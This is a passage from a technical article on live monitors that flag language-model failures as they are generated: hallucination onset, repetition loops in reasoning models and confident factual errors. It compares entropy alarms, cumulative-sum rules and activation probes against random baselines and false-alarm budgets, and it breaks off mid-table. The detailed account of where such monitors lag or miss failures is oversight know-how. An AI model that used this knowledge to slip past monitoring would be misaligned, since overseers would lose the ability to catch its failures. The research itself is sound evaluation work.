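During the test, the score at each token may depend only on the text up to that token. This rule is easy to break by accident. For example, smoothing a score over tokens on both sides, or dividing a token's position by the final length of the response, uses information that a live monitor would not have.

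### Scoring the alarms against the onset

The detection rate is the share of failed responses that raise an alarm anywhere. The early-warning rate is the share of these detected failures in which the first alarm comes before the onset. PREWARN also reports the median lead across all detected failures, where a negative lead means the first alarm came before the onset.

Warning coverage counts tokens instead of responses. It is the share of tokens that reach the threshold within the warning window, which De Negri and colleagues set at the 256 tokens just before the onset, pooled over all failed responses. In this made-up example, a monitor with a frozen threshold has run on six failed responses:

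| Response | Onset | First alarm | Lead | Flagged tokens in the warning window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 310 | −90 | 45 |
| B | 650 | 700 | +50 | 0 |
| C | 900 | 880 | −20 | 12 |
| D | 300 | none | – | 0 |
| E | 1,200 | 1,205 | +5 | 0 |
| F | 500 | 20 | −480 | 0 |

Five of the six responses raised an alarm, so the detection rate is 0.83. Three of those five did so before the onset, which gives an early-warning rate of 0.60. The median lead is −20 tokens. The monitor flagged 57 of the 1,536 tokens in the six warning windows, for a warning coverage of 0.037.

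The early-warning rate leaves out response D, where the monitor never fired. The share of all failures that the monitor flagged before the onset is the early-warning rate times the detection rate, or 0.60 × 0.83 = 0.50. The correction is larger for a monitor that rarely fires. If a monitor raises an alarm on 10 of 100 failures, and 9 of those alarms come before the onset, its early-warning rate is 0.90, but it gives early warning of only 9% of failures.

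Response F's alarm came 480 tokens before the onset and counts as an early warning, though it may have had nothing to do with the failure. This alarm does not increase warning coverage. But a monitor that flags tokens throughout a response will also flag many in the window, which does increase warning coverage. PREWARN therefore also reports the share of flagged tokens before the window. If flags become more common as the onset approaches, the score is probably responding to something that precedes the failure.

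Chance alone produces some early warnings. To measure how many, De Negri and colleagues calculate what would happen if a monitor flagged each token at random with a fixed probability $q$. A healthy response of $T_r$ tokens then escapes without an alarm with probability $(1-q)^{T_r}$. To use up the same budget, they choose $q$ so that these probabilities average $1-\beta$:

$$\operatorname{mean}_{r \in \mathcal{H}}\,(1-q)^{T_r} = 1-\beta$$

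If every healthy response has 500 tokens and the budget is 5%, $q$ is about 0.0001. In a failed response of 4,096 tokens with its onset at token 1,000, random alarms have a 34% chance of firing somewhere and a 10% chance of firing before the onset. A monitor with no information therefore has an early-warning rate of 0.28. In De Negri and colleagues' data, the random reference had early-warning rates between 0.17 and 0.34 at a 5% budget, so a rate of 0.30 from a real monitor would be hard to interpret without that reference.

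### How a high AUROC can hide late alarms

Random scores can also have a high AUROC. AUROC for whole responses usually uses each response's highest token score, and a longer response has more chances of a high score. If all the scores are random, the highest score across the failed response of 4,096 tokens and a healthy one of 500 is equally likely to fall on any token. It therefore falls in the failed response 89% of the time, which gives an AUROC of 0.89 from length alone. The random reference in De Negri and colleagues' data had an AUROC between 0.88 and 0.90 for the same reason.

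Taking the highest score in a response also discards where that score occurred. De Negri and colleagues rearranged or removed the other scores in each response while keeping the highest. The AUROC and the threshold stayed the same, but the early-warning rate ranged from about 0.01 to 0.96.

Computing AUROC over tokens instead of responses does not solve the problem if tokens from before and after the onset go into the same pool. AUROC is an average over the positive cases, so the larger group dominates. Suppose a score is no better than chance on 256 tokens before the onset (0.5) and nearly perfect on 3,000 tokens after it (0.98). The pooled AUROC is

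$$\frac{256 \times 0.5 + 3000 \times 0.98}{3256} \approx 0.94$$

Pooling of this kind seems to have raised the AUROC reported for the Epic Sepsis Model, which repeatedly scores each patient from the electronic record. The AUROC fell from 0.87 to 0.62 when only scores from before patients met the formal criteria for sepsis were counted, and to 0.47 when only scores from before clinicians recognised the condition were counted. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) took the first order for a culture, a lactate test, antibiotics or fluids as the sign of recognition.

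The drop from 0.62 to 0.47 shows why the choice of cut-off matters. According to 2 Minute Medicine's *artificial intelligence prediction model demonstrates limited potential for early sepsis detection* (2024), signs of treatment came before the formal criteria were met in 84.8% of sepsis cases. Many predictions made before the criteria were met therefore still came after doctors had begun to respond. The model may partly have picked up the doctors' suspicion from the record. In Smith's article *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection*, co-author Donna Tjandra says that data collected after doctors suspect sepsis can make the model look strong without showing that it would help anyone.

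That result came from one medical centre and the first version of the model. A later test of version 2 at four sites, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, found only a small drop, from an AUROC of between 0.82 and 0.92 across the sites to between 0.80 and 0.90 when measured against clinicians' recognition. The median prediction came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before recognition, depending on the site. That figure covers only patients whom the model correctly flagged, so it has the same limitation as the lead in PREWARN. The size of the drop also depends on how researchers define the event. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* reports that excluding predictions made after orders for blood cultures and intravenous antibiotics lowered the AUROC slightly under one definition of sepsis and not at all under two others.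 For a language model, the equivalent precaution is to report results from before the onset separately and to say how the onset was defined.

### Adding up evidence with a cumulative sum

A threshold on single tokens misses a run of tokens that are each only slightly suspicious. A moving window can catch such a run, but someone has to choose its length. The cumulative-sum rule, which E. S. Page published in 1954, needs no fixed length. It keeps a running total of the evidence for and against a failure, and resets the total to zero whenever it falls below zero.

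The evidence from each token is a log-likelihood ratio. Let $X_t$ be what the monitor measures at token $t$, such as its entropy, let $p_1$ describe how often each value occurs in failing text, and let $p_0$ do the same for healthy text. ("Likelihood" here refers to the measurement, not to the probability that the language model gave to the token.) The running total is

$$S_t = \max\left(0,\; S_{t-1} + \ln\frac{p_1(X_t)}{p_0(X_t)}\right)$$

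An entropy value that is three times as common in failing text adds ln 3, or 1.10. One that is half as common subtracts 0.69. The monitor raises an alarm when the total reaches a limit, which is 2.5 in this example:

| Token | Log-likelihood ratio | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.4 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 1.1 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 2.8 |

The alarm comes at the fifth token, although no single token contributed more than 1.1. Without the reset to zero, the total would have reached only 2.2. In practice the difference would be much larger, because hundreds of healthy tokens would have pushed the total far below zero, and it would have to rise back to zero before it could approach the threshold.

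If the failure began at token 3, the lead is +2. The rule is designed to react after a change, so it warns early only if the measurements start to shift before the failure begins. An engineer can set the rule's limit like any other threshold, by finding the highest running total in each healthy validation response and applying the budget.

The two distributions are seldom known, so a common substitute for the log-likelihood ratio is the log-odds $\ln(\hat{p}_t/(1-\hat{p}_t))$, where $\hat{p}_t$ is a trained classifier's estimate of the probability that a token belongs to a failure. Subtracting a constant halfway between the average log-odds on healthy tokens and on failing tokens makes the total fall, on average, with healthy tokens and rise with failing ones.

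### How quickly a monitor catches a hallucination

*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) applied the cumulative-sum rule to the document-based answers in RAGTruth, where human annotators marked unsupported or contradicted passages. The test covered 2,700 responses from older models, 943 of which contained at least one hallucination. The first marked token counted as the onset.

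Each token had 33 features. Twenty described the text, for example whether a word also appears in the source document. Seven came from a model that estimates whether the source supports or contradicts each sentence. The other six were likelihood signals, including log-probability and entropy. The onset study describes these six as coming from the model that generated the responses, but the companion paper that introduced the features computed the six with TinyLlama, a small model that wrote none of the responses.

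Itkin first asked how fast any detector could be. A result that Gary Lorden proved in 1971 gives a lower bound on the average delay:

$$\text{delay} \ge \frac{\ln \gamma}{D}$$

where $\gamma$ is the average number of healthy tokens between false alarms and $D$ is the average evidence that each failing token provides, measured as a log-likelihood ratio. The bound holds in the limit of rare false alarms. Itkin estimated $D$ at 3.5, so with one false alarm per 100 healthy tokens the bound is 4.6 / 3.5, or about 1.3 tokens. A different way of estimating $D$ gave 1.6.

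Actual detectors were far slower. At the same false-alarm rate, the results were:

| Detector | Average delay when it caught the onset (tokens) | Share of onsets caught |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on single tokens | 30.8 | 0.31 |
| Decision trees on single tokens | 17.9 | 0.40 |
| Recurrent network with a plain threshold | 13.4 | 0.30 |
| Recurrent network with a cumulative sum | 11.5 | 0.24 |

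The fastest detector took about nine times as long as the bound. Part of this gap comes from the bound itself, which assumes that each token supplies independent evidence. Many of the features overlap from one token to the next, so the true minimum is probably higher than 1.3 and the detectors closer to it. (Itkin draws the opposite conclusion, that the true gap is at least as large as the measured one.)

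Most of the improvement over logistic regression came from a better score for each token. Switching to decision trees made the alarm come 12.9 tokens earlier, and adding a cumulative sum gained another 4.5. The recurrent network's further gain of 1.9 tokens was within the margin of error. Recalibrating the scores helped little. Dividing all the log-odds by the same number changes the stated confidence but not the order or timing of the alarms, and a more flexible correction increased the evidence per token by only 12%. A faster alarm requires measurements that separate healthy from failing tokens more clearly.

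The false-alarm rate in this study is very loose for such short responses. RAGTruth responses average about 120 tokens, so random alarms at a rate of one per 100 tokens would flag 70% of healthy responses. Limiting false alarms to 5% of healthy responses would require a rate of no more than about one per 2,300 tokens.

The low share of caught onsets also needs careful reading, because Itkin counted an alarm before the onset as a miss, so frequent false alarms reduce the number of onsets caught. This rule makes sense for measuring delay, but it does not separate useful warnings from false alarms. In a 120-token response with the onset halfway through, random alarms at the same rate would catch 25% of onsets, with an average delay of about 27 tokens. By that standard, logistic regression is hard to distinguish from chance. The recurrent network with a cumulative sum caught no more onsets than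 chance would, but was clearly faster. This comparison is only approximate, because the study has no random baseline and its onsets fall at many different positions.

Even 11.5 tokens is slow for this kind of failure. The companion paper, *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (Itkin, 2026), puts the median length of a hallucinated passage in RAGTruth at 5 tokens, so the typical passage ends before an alarm with that delay would come. The companion paper's features also include each token's position relative to the full length of the response, and support and contradiction scores for whole sentences. A live monitor has neither when a token first appears, so unless the onset study changed these features, the delays it reports are too optimistic for live use.

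The onset study does not show how much the log-probabilities contributed to speed, because it never removed them. The companion paper partly answers this for ranking tokens. Used alone, log-probability had an AUROC of 0.549 and entropy 0.551, compared with 0.641 for the best measure of support from the source. A recurrent network that read the finished response in both directions reached 0.832 with the text features alone and 0.845 with all 33 features. The likelihood signals and support scores together therefore added only 0.013.

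That result is weak, but TinyLlama's uncertainty about another model's text is a poor substitute for the uncertainty of the model that wrote it. Some of what TinyLlama measured was writing style, since the entropy gap between hallucinated and sound answers to the same question was 0.295 when different models wrote them and 0.090 when the same model wrote both. Still, its average entropy rose from 1.18 just before a hallucinated passage to 1.66 at the passage's first token. Itkin also cites Jakob Snel and Seong Joon Oh (2025), who found that entropy identified the first token of a hallucination with an AUROC near 0.8 but was close to chance on later tokens. If the evidence is concentrated in one token, a cumulative sum has little more to add afterward, and an alarm at that token has a lead of zero, which is just too late to count as a warning.

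## Repetition loops, where confidence alarms come too late

In a repetition loop, a model writes the same passage again and again, usually until it reaches the limit on response length. Uncertainty falls once the text has started to repeat, whereas some hallucinations begin with a rise in uncertainty at the first wrong token. An alarm for high perplexity therefore does not go off during a loop, and an alarm for low perplexity goes off only after the repetition has begun.

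Loop rates vary by model and task. De Negri and colleagues found loops in 3.2% of test responses from Apertus, 7.8% from Llama and 8.6% from Mistral. Reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, can loop far more often. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested nine open reasoning models on problems from AIME, a mathematics contest for American high-school students. They counted a response as looping if the same run of 30 tokens appeared at least 20 times. When the models always chose the most likely token, a 1.5-billion-parameter model looped in 76% of its responses, and a 32-billion-parameter model from the same family looped in 37%. Sampling at a higher temperature removed most of the loops.

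### How a loop feeds itself

A loop can begin at a point where the model is quite unsure. Suppose that at some step in a proof the model can either move forward or go back to something easy, such as restating a known fact. In the training data, the writer goes back with probability $p$ and otherwise takes the right step forward. If the model can't tell the right step from $n-1$ others, Pipis and colleagues show that training spreads the forward probability evenly over all $n$:

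$$P(\text{back}) = p, \qquad P(\text{each step forward}) = \frac{1-p}{n}$$

With $p = 0.3$ and $n = 5$, going back has a probability of 0.30 and each of the five forward steps has a probability of 0.14. A model that always takes the likeliest option therefore goes back, even though the training data went forward 70% of the time. When it reaches the same point again, it goes back again. Small models that Pipis and colleagues trained on a path-finding task with these numbers looped in this way.

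The same task produced loops for a second reason. When five routes were equally good, the trained model should have given each a probability of 0.2, but it gave some slightly more, and the same route ranked highest on 80% of consecutive visits. Always taking the most likely route therefore meant trying the same dead end repeatedly. Raising the temperature largely eliminated these loops, but it helped less where the right step was hard to learn. In that case, the model took an average of 67.4 steps at a temperature of 1, compared with 24.6 for a perfect learner, so a response can include many unnecessary steps without containing a loop that a monitor could detect.

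In both cases, the probabilities are ordinary when the loop starts. Pipis and colleagues report the same pattern in text from real reasoning models, where the next-token probabilities look fairly normal at first and confidence grows as the text repeats. They reproduced this growth by making one in 1,000 training examples a pure loop that only went back and forth between the starting point and the first junction.

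An ideal learner's calculation explains the effect. In an ordinary example, the walk steps forward to the junction with probability 0.7 and then goes back with probability 0.3, so it completes one circuit with probability 0.21. A pure loop completes every circuit. After $k$ circuits and one more step forward to the junction, the odds that the text is a pure loop are

$$\frac{0.001}{0.999} \times \frac{1}{0.7} \times \left(\frac{1}{0.21}\right)^{k}$$

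The probability of going back again is 0.30 at the first visit, 0.32 after two circuits, 0.60 after four and 0.96 after six, so the negative log-probability of the repeated step falls from 1.20 to 0.04. A few repeats are weak evidence that the text is a loop, but after six it is almost certain, and the model's best prediction is more repetition. The trained model's probability of going back also rose toward 1. When its training data contained no pure loops, that probability stayed roughly constant.

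In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) looked for the mechanism behind loops by measuring attention in two reasoning models. Attention is the weight a model gives each earlier token when it predicts the next one. Most of it went to the first few tokens of the text and to the latest 128. Once the latest tokens were copies of earlier ones, they received more attention, which made another copy more likely. In their plots, entropy drops to nearly zero as soon as the text starts repeating. This need not contradict the gradual growth that Pipis and colleagues describe, because Duan and colleagues mark the start at the first repeated text, when the model has already written the passage once at ordinary confidence.

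Perplexity falls steadily during a repetition loop, so by that measure the response looks better after it has failed. For example, if the first 1,000 tokens of a response have an average negative log-probability of 0.5 and the next 3,000 are a loop with an average of 0.01, perplexity is 1.65 before the loop and 1.14 over the whole response.

### Seven alarms on three models

A monitor for loops has to treat low uncertainty as the warning sign. De Negri and colleagues tested such alarms and several others on Apertus 8B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. They sampled responses at a temperature of 0.7, with a limit of 4,096 tokens. The main test covered 365 of the 3,630 prompts and contained 116 loops from Apertus, 284 from Llama and 315 from Mistral. Humans checked where each loop began. The test allowed false alarms on up to 5% of healthy responses.

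Two of the alarms use confidence, averaging token entropy or negative log-probability over the last 256 or 512 tokens and firing when the average is low. Three others use only the text. The repeat count is how many times the latest run of 24 to 96 tokens has already occurred. The repeated-phrase share is the fraction of short phrases in the last 1,024 to 4,096 tokens that are repeats. The repeated-token share is the same measure for single tokens, counting a token as a repeat if it also appeared within the previous 1,024. None of the five alarms requires training, although De Negri and colleagues chose the window lengths using validation data.

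The last two alarms are activation probes trained to give a high score starting 256 tokens before the onset. A frozen probe uses the model's internal states as they are and adds almost no computation. An adapted probe also uses small additional weights trained in the layers below it, so those layers have to run a second time. The training data contained between 567 and 1,668 labelled loops per model.

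Each cell below gives the values for Apertus, Llama and Mistral in that order.

| Alarm | AUROC | Detection rate | Early-warning rate | Median lead (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random alarms | 0.890 / 0.881 / 0.903 | 0.32 / 0.29 / 0.35 | 0.246 / 0.340 / 0.167 | +985 / +632 / +1,254 |
| Windowed entropy | 0.997 / 0.966 / 0.993 | 1.00 / 0.84 / 0.97 | 0.112 / 0.118 / 0.075 | +536 / +964 / +496 |
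| Windowed negative log-probability | 0.996 / 0.969 / 0.992 | 1.00 / 0.94 / 0.98 | 0.129 / 0.097 / 0.052 | +400 / +945 / +347 |
| Repeat count | 0.997 / 0.899 / 0.954 | 0.99 / 0.81 / 0.91 | 0.139 / 0.297 / 0.066 | +187 / +156 / +156 |
| Repeated-phrase share | 0.982 / 0.995 / 0.998 | 0.93 / 0.99 / 1.00 | 0.296 / 0.358 / 0.203 | +148 / +231 / +192 |
| Repeated-token share | 0.998 / 0.998 / 0.997 | 1.00 / 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.267 / 0.359 / 0.200 | +230 / +262 / +301 |
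| Frozen probe | 0.999 / 0.999 / 0.992 | 1.00 / 1.00 / 0.99 | 0.658 / 0.594 / 0.262 | −172 / −137 / +108 |
| Adapted probe | 0.998 / 0.995 / 0.995 | 1.00 / 1.00 / 0.99 | 0.716 / 0.578 / 0.393 | −232 / −182 / +44 |

A high AUROC does not show that a signal gives early warning. On Apertus, windowed negative log-probability has an AUROC of 0.996 and detects every loop, but its median alarm comes 400 tokens after the onset. The frozen probe has almost the same AUROC, 0.999, and its median alarm comes 172 tokens before the onset. AUROC is also a poor guide to which layer to probe. It stayed above 0.96 for the frozen probe at every layer of Apertus, while warning coverage was seven times higher at the best layer than at the worst.

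A made-up example shows why confidence alarms lag. Suppose ordinary text has an average negative log-probability of 0.5, repeated text has 0.01, and the loop repeats a passage of 100 tokens. The first pass through the passage is ordinary text, so the average doesn't start to fall until 100 tokens after the onset. With a 256-token window, the average drops below a threshold of 0.1 once the window contains 209 repeated tokens, so the alarm comes 308 tokens after the onset. A 32-token window would shorten the delay to 126 tokens, but no window could shorten it to less than 100.

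Short windows also fail because healthy responses contain short stretches of near-certain text, such as a copied equation, that can score as high as a loop. In the validation data, with a 1% budget, windows of 8 to 64 tokens flagged at most 2% of the tokens inside loops. For Llama, the hardest case, no window of any length flagged even 4% of loop tokens at that budget. Its healthy responses evidently include long passages of very high confidence.

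The threshold is also higher because De Negri and colleagues count temporary loops as healthy. If an engineer wanted to catch these too and relabeled them as failures, the confidence alarms would probably look somewhat faster.

Late alarms are still useful for loops, because a loop does its damage mainly by wasting tokens, and stopping it after a few repeats prevents most of the waste. On Apertus, the rule that fires only at the 4,096-token limit fired a median of 3,276 tokens after the loop began, so the median loop began at about token 820. An alarm 400 tokens after that would save roughly 2,900 tokens. The negative log-probability alarm is a reasonable way to cut off loops on Apertus and Mistral, where it flagged more than 80% of loop tokens, but on Llama it flagged only 46%. The repetition rules generally fired sooner on all three models, and they need no access to probabilities.

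### How many loops get a warning

The early-warning rate covers only detected loops, so multiplying it by the detection rate gives the share of all loops that had an early warning. For random alarms on Apertus, that is 0.32 × 0.246, or about 8%.

| Alarm | Apertus | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random alarms | 8% | 10% | 6% |
| Windowed entropy | 11% | 10% | 7% |
| Windowed negative log-probability | 13% | 9% | 5% |
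| Repeat count | 14% | 24% | 6% |
| Repeated-phrase share | 28% | 35% | 20% |
| Repeated-token share | 27% | 36% | 20% |
| Frozen probe | 66% | 59% | 26% |
| Adapted probe | 72% | 58% | 39% |

The confidence alarms warn of 5% to 13% of loops, and random alarms warn of 6% to 10%. The best confidence alarm is negative log-probability on Apertus, which warns of about 15 of 116 loops, compared with 9 expected by chance. On Mistral, it warns of slightly fewer than expected by chance. The results are similar with a wider budget. At 10%, the same alarm warns of 10% to 17% of loops, and random alarms warn of 12% to 19%.

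Both long-window repetition rules warn of about three and a half times as many loops as random alarms do, on every model and with the same budget of false alarms. De Negri and colleagues conclude that no untrained alarm warns "much more often than random alarms". That is true of the early-warning rate, which covers only the loops where an alarm fired. On Apertus, this rate is 0.296 for the repeated-phrase share and 0.246 for random alarms, but the repeated-phrase share fired on 93% of the loops and random alarms on only 32%.

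The two ways of counting measure different things. The early-warning rate tests whether an alarm's timing is related to the onset, and the repetition rules show little sign of that. On Mistral, they flagged about the same share of tokens in the 256 before the onset as earlier in the response. They measure how repetitive the response has been so far, and some responses that end in a loop are repetitive from the beginning. Someone deciding whether to stop a response may not care why the warning came, but this kind of warning can't show when the loop will start, and a response that is repetitive for a good reason, such as a long list of cases, could easily trigger it.

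A warning's value also depends on how many false alarms come with it. If 3.2% of 10,000 Apertus responses loop, there are 320 loops and 9,680 healthy responses, and a 5% budget allows 484 false alarms. The next table shows how many loops each alarm would warn of, assuming the budget holds exactly.

| Budget | False alarms | Random alarms | Windowed negative log-probability | Repeated-phrase share | Frozen probe |
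|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 97 | 5 | 11 | 33 | 134 |
| 5% | 484 | 25 | 41 | 88 | 211 |
| 10% | 968 | 50 | 55 | 124 | 240 |

At a 5% false-alarm budget, when an alarm goes off before any loop has started, the chance that a loop is coming is 41 in 525, or 8%, with negative log-probability and 30% with the frozen probe. Most of the probe's advance alarms are therefore still false. (The probe slightly exceeded its budget in the test, at 5.6%, which would mean 542 false alarms.) Raising the probe's budget from 1% to 5% adds about five false alarms for every extra correct warning, and raising it from 5% to 10% adds about 17. That many false alarms may be acceptable if each alarm only makes the model draw a new continuation, but probably not if it interrupts the user.

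### How far the probe results can be trusted

The study counts onset from the first token of the loop, which makes every alarm look later than if it counted from the first visible repeat. Counting from the first visible repeat would add the length of one cycle to every lead and turn some late repetition alarms into warnings. It would help the confidence alarms less. A typical negative log-probability alarm on Apertus would become a warning only if the first cycle were longer than 400 tokens, and a cycle of a sentence or two is much shorter.

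Response length is a more serious problem. On Apertus and Llama, loops usually begin after the point where a healthy response would have ended, so a probe could do well by estimating how long the response has been running. None of the alarms in the comparison tests this directly. The obvious control is a rule that fires at a fixed position in every response. If only 5% of healthy Llama responses ran past token 1,100, a rule that fired there would stay within the budget. It would also warn of more than half of all loops, since the median onset is at about token 1,140. That is close to the frozen probe's 59%, and the rule wouldn't measure anything about the model.

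Some evidence suggests that the probes do more than this. On both models, the frozen probe flags more tokens as the onset approaches. On Apertus, even more than 1,000 tokens before the onset, the adapted probes flag a larger share of tokens in responses that will loop than they do at any of the first 2,048 positions in healthy responses. Length alone doesn't explain that difference. On Llama, the probes flag healthy responses at the same rate once the responses are long enough, so length may explain part of the result.

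Adapting the probe more than doubled warning coverage on every model but hardly raised the early-warning rate, because many of the additional flags came long before the onset, in responses that already had an early alarm. Someone who acts on the first alarm therefore gets most of the benefit from the frozen probe, without the second run through the layers.

The probes work less well on new kinds of prompt. On the programming and medical questions, which were not in the training data, the frozen probe warned of 46% of loops on Apertus, 20% on Llama and 11% on Mistral. Part of the drop comes from the overly strict threshold, which only 0.3% of healthy responses reached. The study's clearest case of a confidence alarm beating chance was on Mistral, where the negative log-probability alarm warned of about 16% of loops, compared with 7% for random alarms. It also did better than the frozen probe,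 but it raised false alarms on 4.1% of healthy responses.

Averages over the new prompts can mislead. The adapted probe on Llama warned of 53% of the loops, but that figure combines about 95% on programming questions with 2% on medical ones. On Apertus it warned of all the loops, but there were only 24. On Mistral, one version of the adapted probe warned of an average of 73% of the loops over three training runs, with a standard deviation of 41 percentage points. A builder should test a probe on each kind of prompt the system will receive, and train it more than once before trusting its results.

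Mistral's probes are late even on familiar prompts, and there may be no earlier signal for them to detect. Its loops start at a median of about token 410, which leaves little text for predicting them. The probes flagged tokens just before the loop at about the same rate as earlier tokens, and the rate rose only after the loop had begun. Adaptation raised the flag rate throughout the text before the loop, but the rate still didn't increase as the loop approached. De Negri and colleagues suggest using a Mistral probe to detect loops instead of predicting them.

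### Longer leads in reasoning models

Duan and colleagues report much earlier warnings. They built LoopBench, a set of 700 problems that tend to cause loops, such as long division to hundreds of digits or puzzles about who is lying. Numerical loops, in which digits repeat, occurred in models of every type, while loops of whole sentences occurred mainly in reasoning models. Closed models looped less than most open ones, but Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, both from 2025, still looped on about 5% to 7% of the problems.

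Their monitor targets loops of sentences. It averages the model's internal states over each sentence, scores the average with a linear classifier, and adds up the scores with the cumulative-sum rule. It raises an alarm when the total stays above a limit for three to five sentences in a row. Across eight reasoning models, the monitor flagged 64% to 76% of loops before the repetition, with an average lead of 1,306 to 1,872 tokens. These percentages are shares of all loops, so they can be compared directly with the table above, where the frozen probe reached 26% to 66%.

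The difference shrinks once false alarms are counted. The monitor fired on 24% to 34% of healthy responses, five to seven times the false-alarm rate that De Negri and colleagues allowed. On the 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, it warned of 76% of loops and flagged 28% of healthy responses. At a loop rate of 3.2%, 10,000 responses would produce 243 correct alarms and about 2,710 false ones, so 8% of the alarms would be correct. That share is no better than with negative log-probability on Apertus, although the monitor would warn of six times as many loops. On a workload like LoopBench, where the DeepSeek model fell into sentence loops on 37% of the problems, about 62% of the alarms would be correct.

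There are also surprisingly many false alarms, given how Duan and colleagues set the limit. They describe taking the highest total among 50 healthy calibration responses and multiplying it by at least 1.2. If new healthy responses came from the same source, only about one in 51 would exceed even the unmultiplied maximum. The actual false-alarm rate of one in four or one in three suggests that the test responses differed from the calibration set, or that the limit worked differently in practice.

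Most of the long lead probably comes from how the onset is defined. Duan and colleagues place it where sentences begin to repeat word for word, but they found that the model already repeats the same few ideas in different words before that point. In an example from Pipis and colleagues, a model derived the same fact several times before it got stuck repeating one statement. If the onset is instead the point where the reasoning stops making progress, many of these early warnings come after the failure has begun. They are still useful because most of the wasted tokens come later, but their lead can't be compared with the 137 to 232 tokens that De Negri and colleagues measured from an earlier onset. The averages also leave out loops where the alarm came late or not at all.

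A finding from the same study suggests that likelihood signals could work better than they have in the results so far. Before a loop of repeated sentences, unusually many sentences began with words such as "But" and "Wait". The model's entropy tends to be high at these points because the reasoning could go in many directions. Uncertainty may therefore rise before the loop and collapse after it begins. The confidence alarms in De Negri and colleagues' test respond only to the collapse. An alarm that responds to the rise would be more likely to come before the loop, but healthy reasoning also contains many second thoughts, and neither study measured how many false alarms this would cause.

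The benefit of an early warning depends on the action that follows it. Duan and colleagues inserted an instruction to conclude and give the answer. Inserting it at the early alarm instead of after three repeats raised the share of sentence loops in which a 7-billion-parameter model finished its reasoning from 0.80 to 0.88. The test had 50 loops, so the gain was four responses, and a finished response can still be wrong. Pipis and colleagues tried handing the work to a stronger model. They took a response from a 1.5-billion-parameter model just before its final loop and had its 32-billion-parameter teacher model continue from the same text. The larger model made substantial progress and did not loop, even when it always chose the most likely token.

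## Factual and reasoning errors made with high confidence

A confident error can be predictable from its first token, unlike a repetition loop, which starts at ordinary confidence and becomes predictable as it goes on. An alarm for uncertainty would then not go off at any point. Suppose a model has to name the year a bridge opened, and each year is one token. If the model has learned little about the bridge, it might give four years a probability of 0.25 each, for a token entropy of 1.39. If it gives one wrong year 0.98 and another year 0.02, the entropy is 0.10. A correct year with a probability of 0.98 would have the same entropy and negative log-probability, so no formula that uses only these numbers can tell the two answers apart.

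Some confident errors are unavoidable even with perfect calibration. If a perfectly calibrated model gives 10,000 answers with a confidence of 0.95, about 500 will be wrong, and an alarm based on confidence can't distinguish them from the rest because all the scores are the same. Other errors come from bad training data. *Revisiting Hallucination Detection with Effective Rank-Based Uncertainty* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes an uncertainty-based detector but notes that hallucinations also occur at low uncertainty, for example when the model has learned something wrong or outdated. A model can also answer a question wrongly with high confidence even though it usually answers that question correctly.

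### Testing whether the model knows the answer

Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, looked for such errors in models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, extended the work and sorted hallucinations by whether the model knows the answer and how certain it is:

| | High certainty | Low certainty |
|---|---|---|
| Model knows the answer | Certainty misalignment | Hesitation |
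| Model does not know the answer | Uninformed guess | Informed hedging |

Both studies count a model as knowing the answer to a trivia question if all six of its attempts exactly match the reference answer. The model produces one attempt by always taking the likeliest token and five by sampling at a temperature of 0.5, and the prompt includes three solved examples. In *HACK*, models passed this test on 65% to 67% of TriviaQA questions and 31% to 35% of Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. They got all six wrong on most of the other questions, and fewer than 6% of questions had a mix of right and wrong answers.

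The researchers then asked the known questions again with a different prompt and kept the wrong answers. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* used one prompt in which a child asks for help with a school project, and another, with deliberate spelling mistakes, about two students, Alice and Bob, who only need to pass a test. *HACK* added more ordinary requests, along with instructions to be accurate. Even with such an instruction, Mistral changed its answer for the location of the Java Trench from the Indian Ocean to the Pacific, and Gemma changed its answer from "pentahedron" to "pentagon". The models answered 4% to 14% of the known questions incorrectly, depending on the model, prompt and dataset.

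Six matching answers are good evidence that a model can produce the right answer, but they don't explain why it fails later. Some of the failures may come from the change of format, because the second prompt contained one solved example instead of three. *HACK* tested the split between known and unknown answers by steering, or changing a model's internal states while it writes. The researchers averaged the states for right answers and for wrong answers separately, then added a multiple of the difference to push the model toward right answers. This corrected 13% to 21% of the errors on known questions and 5% to 7% of those on unknown questions. The gap supports the split, although most errors on known questions remained.

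### How the studies define high certainty

Both studies measured certainty in three ways: the probability of the first token of the answer, the gap between that probability and the runner-up's, and semantic entropy. Each measure needs a cut-off between certain and uncertain. With $C$ for the certainty of an answer, $H$ for the set of hallucinations and $F$ for the set of correct answers, the studies chose the cut-off that makes the fewest mistakes:

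$$T^* = \arg\min_t \left( \left|\{h \in H : C(h) > t\}\right| + \left|\{f \in F : C(f) < t\}\right| \right)$$

The first term counts hallucinations classed as certain, and the second counts correct answers classed as uncertain. The researchers used equal numbers of hallucinations and correct answers, because correct answers would otherwise dominate the sum. In a made-up example, a cut-off of 0.5 classes 20% of hallucinations as certain and 10% of correct answers as uncertain, while a cut-off of 0.2 gives 50% and 2%. With 100 answers of each kind, the higher cut-off makes 30 mistakes and the lower one makes 52. With 100 hallucinations and 1,900 correct answers, the higher one makes 210 and the lower one makes 88, so using the natural proportions would favour the lower cut-off, even though it classes half of the hallucinations as certain instead of a fifth.

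Equal numbers thus give a cautious estimate of how common confident errors are, and a deployed monitor may miss more of them. An engineer who can accept false alarms on only 5% of correct answers could not use the cut-off of 0.5 in this example, because it flags 10%.

*Trust Me, I'm Wrong* found that 10% to 40% of the hallucinations on known questions were above the cut-off. *HACK*, which used 56 everyday prompts, found 9% to 43%. The table gives *HACK*'s percentages for three of the models, with TriviaQA first and Natural Questions second.

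| Certainty measure | Mistral 7B | Mistral 7B Instruct | Gemma 2 9B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
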